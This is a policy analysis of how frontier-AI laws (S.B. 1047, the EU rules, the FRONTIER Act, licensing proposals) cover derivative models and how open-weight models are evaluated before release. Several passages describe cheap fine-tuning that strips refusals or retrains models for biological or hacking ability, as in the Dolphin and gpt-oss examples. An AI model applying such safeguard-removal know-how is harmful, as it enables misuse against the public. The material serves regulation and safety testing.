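Many of these arguments first became prominent in the debate over S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Critics said that falling computing costs would bring more and more companies over it, so a later amendment also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million. At a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^26 operations costs exactly that much. If the price halves, a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the amount of compute needed to be covered rises as computing gets cheaper. The amendment therefore protected smaller companies, but it did not address cheaper ways to build a capable model.

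The sharper disagreement was over developers who release their models openly. By June 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had announced that developers would not be liable for their models once someone else had fine-tuned them with more than 25% of the computing power used to train them originally. Below that threshold, the original developer would remain responsible.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) tested this rule on Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model with published weights. The model gave the Chinese government's answers on Taiwan and on the detention of Uyghurs. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, less than 1/800 of the amount that would have moved responsibility to them. The new version, called Dolphin, gave completely different answers. Howard argued that if the bill did cover large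 models, it would end open releases of them, because no developer can control changes that others can make with so little training.

Howard wanted the law to regulate deployment (running a system that people use) and leave the publication of weights alone, because weights are a list of numbers that can't harm anyone until someone runs them. After the article appeared, Howard learned from the Assembly's privacy committee that the bill's definition of AI was meant to cover whole systems, and that it applied to models because of a drafting error.

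A rule about deployment works when an identifiable business runs the system, but it offers little protection against someone who runs a modified model at home to plan a crime. Howard correctly points out that the crime is already illegal, but legislators want to act earlier to prevent the worst harms. Still, the Qwen example is a serious problem for any rule that divides responsibility by share of compute.

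### Who answers for a derivative model

The EU has nevertheless adopted a rule of this kind, with an even higher share. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the legal test is whether the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission will generally presume it is above the one-third threshold. The new provider is responsible only for the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the original developer cannot use the rule to relabel its own work, because the law treats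 the result as the same model however much further training the developer does.

For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the EU's one-third threshold is 4 × 10^24. At six operations per parameter per token, an outsider would have to train the model on more than 13 trillion tokens to become its provider. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. The same attack on this larger model would take about 9 × 10^19 operations, or roughly one 44,000th of the threshold. A team could therefore remove every safeguard and still legally be only a user, unless the Commission judged the change itself rather than the compute ratio.

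Many outsiders who adapt a model don't know how much compute the original developer used. They instead compare their own compute with one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 for other models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave them with a much lower threshold. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 6.7 × 10^25 for an outsider who knows this and 3.3 × 10^24, or 20 times lower, for one who doesn't.

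The American texts have no such ratio. They add the original training run to any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Taken alone, this makes even a lightly tuned copy of a frontier model a frontier model. It is less certain that the person who tuned it becomes a frontier developer. California and New York require that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, which seems to exclude someone who added a little training to another company's model. The FRONTIER Act and the pre-signature text of the Illinois bill are worded more loosely but probably mean the same. A legislature that wants to avoid a lawsuit over this should write a separate rule for derivative models.

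Under the narrower reading, nobody has to report on most derivative models, but the original developer may still have to consider them before it publishes weights. These laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm to which the deployment materially contributes. A large developer that assesses only the unmodified model could therefore be ignoring a risk the law requires it to assess.

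### Four developers compared

Four invented developers show how differently the boundaries work in practice:

- A large hosted lab has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Over 36 months it earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI.
- An open-weight lab has published the model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It earned $20 million and spent $300 million in the same period.
- A foreign lab has published a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which people use in the United States and the EU. It earned $2 billion, including $900 million last year, and spent $4 billion.
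- An adapter has tuned the foreign lab's model with 10^23 operations and sells the result.

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | State laws | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted lab | Very large | Large | Systemic-risk provider |
| Open-weight lab | Outside | Outside | Presumed systemic-risk provider |
| Foreign lab | Large | Large | Systemic-risk provider |
| Adapter | Probably outside | Probably outside | Usually not a provider |

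All the texts cover the hosted lab, as would a company-based rule that applied above $1 billion in annual spending. None of the American texts cover the open-weight lab, and it spends too little for a company-based rule to apply. Even if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, its revenue would leave it with only the basic duties. The EU covers it because the European threshold is lower and doesn't depend on income, though a generous exemption for open-source models could still exclude it if the exemption extended to the most capable ones. The drawback of the EU's approach is that it also covers many models that pose no unusual danger.

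The foreign lab's nationality doesn't affect its classification. The FRONTIER Act applies to models that companies offer or use in interstate or foreign commerce, and New York's law applies if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model even partly in the state. An American regulator may still be unable to make a foreign company comply.

In the EU, if the foreign lab explicitly excluded European use and the adapter builds the model into a product there anyway, the adapter becomes the provider, however little computing power it used. Otherwise, it would normally become the provider only at 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than the 10^23 it used.

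A legislature could try to close the last gap by lowering the threshold for modifications enough to cover the removal of safeguards, but that would also turn thousands of hobbyists and small businesses into regulated developers. People who upload models anonymously would still be practically out of reach, as the unsigned licensing document acknowledged. The foreign lab's own assessment before publishing the weights therefore has to include what someone who adapts them could do with them.

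## Choosing between licences, vetoes and disclosure duties

Once a law covers a developer, legislators must decide what the government can do about a model it considers dangerous. Under the weakest controls, the developer writes, publishes and follows its own safety rules. Under the strongest, it needs a licence from a regulator before it can start training. The controls in between differ mainly in who decides and what happens if nobody decides in time.

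The FRONTIER Act combines disclosure, audits and an emergency stop power. In its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asks Congress to require government tests of the most capable models. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill is a useful example of a permit system.

| Control | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework (FRONTIER Act) | Becoming a large developer | The developer | Its own risk thresholds | One year after the law passes, or 90 days after becoming large if later | Courts decide on fines |
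| Compliance audit (FRONTIER Act) | Yearly, for large developers | Auditor reports, developer decides | Whether the developer followed its framework | Developer publishes the report within 30 days | None, as the auditor can't block a model |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | At least every six months, for very large developers | Verifier reports, developer decides | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer answers within 30 days | None, as the verifier can't block a model |
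| Government test (OpenAI) | Before public release of the most capable models | Government tests, developer decides | No pass mark | Set by law; developer may release if the test is late | None, as the tester can't block a model |
| Emergency stop (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of that risk | First order lasts up to 45 days | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
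| Permit before release (model bill) | A high-concern model | Three officials | Score for the developer's safety plans | 60 days | Court review |
| Permit before training (model bill) | A high-concern training run | Three officials | Score for the developer's safety plans | 60 days | Court review |

### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure laws leave nearly every judgement to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would explain in its safety framework how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but the bill itself doesn't specify a level of danger at which a developer has to stop. A company that promised only to "consider" its test results could probably release a model with poor results without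 breaking that promise.

Auditors check whether a company kept its promises without judging how good those promises were. The Great American AI Act, the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, adopted and expanded the compulsory audits in the Illinois law, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or receive a fee that depended on the result, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

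The developer would also choose what to black out in the published version. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint, points out that categories such as trade secrets are broad enough to cover almost anything. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the developer to give the government access to the full text.

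The fines may be too small to matter. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with $30 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $27 million a day, so one continuing violation would cost it less than 4% of that. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes penalties that scale with global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

One provision of the FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file a yearly statement of their owners and contacts and pay a fee. This is a register rather than a licence, because the bill gives officials no grounds to refuse a complete and accurate statement.

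### Verifiers who judge the safeguards

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which an auditor does not do. The Commerce Department would license verifiers after examining their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry.

The bill treats safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. In a hypothetical case, a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure even the main dangers, so a verifier's conclusion could easily depend on whether it guesses 1% or 5%.

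The standard also tolerates more danger the more useful a model is, and better measurement would not fix that. A $50 million safeguard that halved the 1% risk would save $2.5 billion in expected losses, but the model already passes without it. Anthropic suggests testing instead whether the model still poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm with its safeguards in place. "Significant" is vague, and this test ignores benefits, but a developer could not pass it just by making the model more useful.

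After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would send the government a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion. The bill sets fines for skipping these steps but none for continuing to offer a model after the verifier has called its safeguards inadequate, although regulations could later make some corrections compulsory. The developer would therefore still decide how to respond to an "inadequate" finding, unless the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, in which case the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

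Verifiers would have a good reason to be strict. They could lose their licence if a model they had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. The arrangement therefore depends on officials being willing to revoke licences, even when only two or three verifiers exist.

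The start date is another weak point. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence, so the wait could be at least about 18 months. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence, so if nobody qualifies, the duty would never begin. The bill's ban on overlapping state rules has no such delay. Because the ban refers to "new" obligations, courts could decide that it spares existing state laws. If they don't, developers could escape the state requirements long before federal ones replace them. Khan identifies the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint.

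### Government tests without a veto

OpenAI would assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would examine the most capable models before public release and recommend improvements. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model regardless of what CAISI found. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

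There is a reasonable case for this. CAISI can draw on classified intelligence and weapons expertise that private evaluators lack, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that no state could fully match these resources. No single official could keep a product from the public, but public findings would still put pressure on a developer, and a company that ignored a warning would have trouble defending itself in court if the model later caused harm.

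Khan accepts that this combination would work for most of the blueprint's purposes, but not for the worst harms, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. The rule on missed deadlines adds to this problem, since the tests would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest.

Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs six weeks to test a model, and the law allows eight weeks. If five developers submit models at the same time, the teams finish two in week 6, two more in week 12 and the last in week 18. Three developers could release their models before CAISI had finished testing them. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit its model when the queue was longest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. One four-week extension would cut the number of untested releases in this example from three to one.

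### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

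1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides that there isn't time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and must show the company the evidence behind the order.
3. The Secretary can follow up with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it after making a new finding. Without a final order, the provisional one expires after 45 days at most.
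4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Developers have the least protection while an order is provisional. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, there would be no ordinary review at all. An official could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on thin evidence. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days but would not have to publish the order. A second order on the same facts would be unlawful, which limits the harm to developers.

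The power may also be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today qualifies even if any disaster is years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, but the drafters should say which meaning they intend.

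#### Anthropic's two designs

Anthropic has put forward two quite different versions of a stop power. In its June framework, Anthropic set out options under which an agency could act after any of four failures:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
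- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One suggested safeguard would prevent it from acting on its own view of the risk. That would make it harder for officials to invent a danger, but it would also leave them unable to act if the evaluator missed a real one.

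The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn would give the government less power. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds nearly match the FRONTIER Act's, so the bills differ mainly in procedure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one.

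Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim does credit the draft with better rules on company security than those in the FRONTIER Act.

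The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which four months earlier had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but it included no licensing of evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state laws.

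One safeguard in the June framework is better than either bill's procedure. The agency could impose a temporary restriction in an emergency, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could act within hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, and the developer would get a judge's decision without first waiting for a final order.

Disagreement over who holds this power has also delayed a Senate bill. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had nearly agreed on it when disputes with Anthropic stalled their talks, according to a report from the outlet Punchbowl relayed by the news service Newsquawk. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions.

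A stop order is useful only if the developer can obey it. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of fines and prison and does not require developers to build or test a shutdown procedure in advance. A shutdown rehearsal would be a sensible addition for a model hosted across several cloud companies.

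### Permission before release or training

Under an emergency power, a model stays available unless the government shows that it is dangerous, whereas under a licensing regime it stays unavailable until the developer shows that it is safe enough. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models. If evaluators can't tell whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, a regulator with an emergency power will probably fail to show that the model is dangerous, and a developer applying for a licence will probably fail to show that it is safe enough.

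Officials can examine a finished model before permitting its release, but to permit training they would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. Smith proposes to reduce this problem by making the licence depend on tests at regular intervals during training, so that the decision doesn't rest only on the developer's initial predictions. The advantage of the earlier permit is that it also covers the risks of theft and internal misuse before release.

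Smith also considers who would run such a system. The Commerce Department has experience with AI testing and export controls. The Department of Energy has the national laboratories, very large computers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. A new agency could specialise but would start with nothing. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality, but speed is hard to achieve in a system that requires official approval before anything can happen.

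### Licensing without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026, the US government came close to running a licensing system that Congress had never approved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out most of the sequence:

- **April:** Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws.
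- **June 2:** President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The public lost access to both until July 1.
- **June 26:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch.
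- **July 8:** Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- **Early August:** The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

No statute required OpenAI to ask permission, but refusing would have been a considerable risk because the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The dates and the companies' own statements support that conclusion well.

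The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, and that another administration might have done the same. Its main objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the action was justified. The government published no test that a model had to pass, no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which makes it harder to rule out a personal or political motive. The administration could, in theory, give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other.

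The episode weakens a common argument against licensing, that government reviews must take many months. The reported approval came 12 days after the limited release of GPT-5.6. But the episode is poor evidence that a quick review can also be good, because the public cannot know what officials examined.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to strike down an order made in any other way. This would limit arbitrary power, but an administration could avoid the procedure by saying that its concern was foreign access to a sensitive technology, not an imminent catastrophe, and using export controls again. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever legal power the government uses,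 which would close that gap.

### How each control could go wrong

Many critics expect strict rules to benefit large companies. Smith warns that complex requirements could entrench a few powerful firms, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's proposals would bring this accusation. The usual reply is that small companies are exempt. Khan considers this reply incomplete because a growing company must still pay for audits and tests when it enters the top tier. If these costs were holding companies back, promising ones would stop just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger rival when they reached it.

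Large firms currently seem at least as likely to weaken the rules that bind them as to tighten the rules for others. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023 and now wants tests that can't block a release. Anthropic asked for a blocking power in June 2026 and then drafted a weak one. This record doesn't fit the simple story that leading firms demand licences to keep others out.

Influence over the tests may matter more than influence over the statute. Khan argues that whoever defines the measure of danger decides what the law means in practice, and under OpenAI's plan CAISI would develop its measures with the companies it tests. Companies could also look for the most lenient evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI, quoted by Hashim, criticised Anthropic's draft on this point, arguing that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding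 audit. The warning signs would be evaluators who never report a serious problem, and developers who change evaluator soon after a serious problem is reported. Anthropic itself suggested two remedies in June: paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random.

Delay does harm even when the final decision is correct, because doctors, programmers and people defending computer systems have to wait for a better tool. The developer's staff may keep using it in the meantime, so a slow permit system that covers only release could widen the gap between what a company can do and what the public can. Companies might also avoid the queue by shipping many small updates, none of which counts as a new model. A law can limit the delay with a firm deadline, but it must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Automatic permission is tolerable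 for a hosted model that the regulator can still halt the following week, but much worse for a release that nobody can reverse.

The shortage of staff affects every control except pure disclosure. Khan reports that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but expects staffing to be the main constraint because AI companies pay far more than the government does. An agency that hires from those companies gains expertise, but some of its new employees may hope to go back, so it needs rules on conflicts of interest. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government staff could do the assessments themselves, which may be quicker than building a new industry of private assessors. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers but require a yearly report to Congress on how many exist and whether they can meet demand. Under OpenAI's plan, the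 main figure to track would be the share of models that developers release because the tests ran late.

Arbitrary decisions are the hardest failure to detect from outside, because an official can always give safety as the reason. The clearest sign would be that the government treats two models with similar test results differently, or sets a condition of release unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a demand about the political content of a model's answers. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standard and would give developers a fast court review. Judges can enforce that standard only if the government must record its reasons and the test results behind them, so a legislature that creates a veto should make that record compulsory from the first day of any order.

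## Testing a model before its weights are released

A pre-release evaluation for hosted access can test the product as its developer will run it, with refusals, filters and account checks in place. Before an open release, testers have to judge what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the version of gpt-oss-120b meant for publication scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. A regulator could not have judged the model's knowledge from that score, because the model had refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, it scored higher than the expert mark of 20%.

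An evaluation for open release has five steps:

1. Choose specific harms, and decide who might try to cause them.
2. Set a baseline by finding out what those people can already do with existing tools.
3. Test the model with its safeguards removed, and again after further training meant to make it more dangerous.
4. Compare the results with the baseline.
5. Decide whether to publish the weights, delay, or offer only hosted access.

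The developer takes the last step under most current laws, and a regulator would take it under a licensing regime.

### Choosing the harms and the baseline

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement that evaluators should judge open releases by their marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out how to do this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Some of them worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open models.

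"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out steps for an analyst to follow. The analyst should name a particular threat and the people behind it, then describe how much of that harm already happens and how society defends against it. Only after that should the analyst look for evidence that open models make the harm worse. The analyst should also consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state any assumptions.

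Marginal risk varies too much between harms to be assessed for a category as broad as "cybersecurity". Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these far easier to produce than Photoshop had, and they saw few workable defences. They also checked seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The risks described in those six may still be real, but the studies alone don't show that open models increased them.

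The low estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024, two years before Anthropic's Mythos, so nobody should reuse it without new tests.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose an attack would cost $100 billion. The expected annual loss is that cost multiplied by the annual chance of an attack.

| What attackers can use | Yearly chance | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 1.0% | $1.0 billion |
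| Existing tools and the hosted model | 1.1% | $1.1 billion |
| Existing tools and the published weights | 1.4% | $1.4 billion |

Publishing the weights adds 0.3 percentage points, or $300 million a year, compared with hosting the model, and 0.4 points, or $400 million a year, compared with not releasing it at all. The right comparison depends on what the developer would otherwise do. For a company that already hosts the model, the relevant figure is $300 million, and on these numbers publishing makes sense only if the extra benefits of openness are worth more than that.

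The result also depends on how good the hosted safeguards are. If attackers got past them easily, hosted access might raise the chance to 1.3%, and publishing would add only $100 million. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. But a developer could exploit this point, because weaker hosted safeguards make open release look safer by comparison.

They also accept that marginal risk can't settle a release decision by itself, because it leaves out the benefits of openness and any danger that nobody has thought of yet. In practice, no test produces a figure like 1.4%. Testers get scores on quizzes and simulated tasks, and somebody has to judge what those scores mean for the chance of a real attack.

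### OpenAI's worst-case study

The best-documented example of the third step comes from OpenAI, which published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could heavily retrain the larger model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. That budget is far larger than the one in the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, who spent less than $80.

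The team trained one version of the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. The team trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but the team did no special training for this because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

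In biology, OpenAI compared the retrained model with human experts on four tests:

| Test | Expert mark | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | 20% | Above |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below |

Some expert marks are harder to beat than others. The 80% mark on hands-on knowledge is the score for the experts' most common answers, and every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the mark for a strong individual expert. The last test is the hardest to cheat on, because it uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own lab work and that nobody could find online.

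The team then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, the baseline for hosted models, in a version without refusals, and with open models including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually not by much. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

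Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level security puzzles, the retrained model came within 3 percentage points of o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

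In biology, a model reaches "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of this level, and OpenAI published the weights.

The study is stronger evidence that gpt-oss was not a large advance over other open models than that it was safe. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

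The comparison with o3 also makes the marginal risk of publishing a model look smaller. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without its refusals to represent the most that an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. That is reasonable as an upper limit, but the public could not use that version, so a published model slightly weaker than it could still give attackers something new.

The hacking results are now a poor guide to what an open model might do. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the leading models were then well below the danger level in cybersecurity, and Anthropic announced Mythos eight months later. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued.

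### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Substantial changes included adding training data on debugging lab procedures and replacing an outdated virology test.

METR's (2025) account of its review for OpenAI shows how limited such a review can be. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at the company's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

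METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The most important disagreement was over the danger threshold. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but would not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but not the score that would have stopped the release. This matters because, according to METR, o3 was close to the threshold. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published procedures. A model slightly weaker than o3 may have been only slightly below the threshold.

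The review also left out a realistic route to harm, which METR notes fell outside OpenAI's assumptions. A biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, and someone with few resources could then misuse it. A regulator could require developers to include such cases, at least for the harms where expert data would help most.

### How rare these tests are

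In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open release and reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

The Apertus team removes its model's refusals before testing for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of capability. But this covers only half of the third step, because an attacker can also train a model to be more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes tests with malicious retraining as uncommon, and adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

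Tests by other people after release won't make up for missing tests before it. Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face host too many models to easily find even those that break their rules, and retraining each one to see how dangerous it could become would take a lot of computing power. The original developer is much better placed to do this testing, and needs to do it only once per release.

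### When the baseline moves

The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. When SecureBio did its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the most capable open model available, and the retrained gpt-oss generally beat it. Moonshot then released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found both competitive with its model. These releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though its own capabilities had not changed.

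If each release is compared only with what is already available, small increases in risk can add up indefinitely. Suppose an attack that would cause $100 billion in losses has a 1.0% chance of happening each year, and a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the chance at the time. Five developers publish one model each, and each model adds 0.1 points. All five pass, which raises the chance to 1.5% and the expected loss by $500 million a year. The regulator would have refused a single model that added the same half a point.

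Bengio and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem and conclude that regulators need a fixed level of tolerable risk as well as a measure of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own study, warning that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level through small steps.

With a fixed ceiling of 1.25%, the regulator would stop the third model, which would raise the chance from 1.2% to 1.3%. But the first two developers would have used up most of the allowance, so the regulator would be refusing a model no worse than theirs. Foreign developers may also push the risk above the ceiling on their own. The regulator would then have to refuse a domestic model even if it added nothing to what people could already download.

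A regulator therefore needs marginal risk to judge what refusing this release would achieve, and total risk to judge whether the country needs stronger defences or an agreement with other governments, whether or not this release goes ahead. Stronger defences would also lower the total. For example, if screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA cut the yearly chance from 1.5% to 1.2%, there would again be room for added risk under the ceiling.

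### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026, uses both measures. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could help them do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They argue that danger thresholds should be lower for open models, because a capability that is tolerable in a model with a host's safeguards may be too dangerous in one whose weights are public.

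They consider capability tests after hostile retraining necessary before open release. They also want developers to test other kinds of tampering, such as merging the model with another one, and to give auditors full access to the weights. Developers should repeat the affected tests after a significant change in the training data, the tools the model can use or the way they release it. A company that has tested a model for hosted access would therefore need to do more testing before publishing the weights.

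The results place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm.
- **Yellow:** The developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model while it evaluates the risks of publication.
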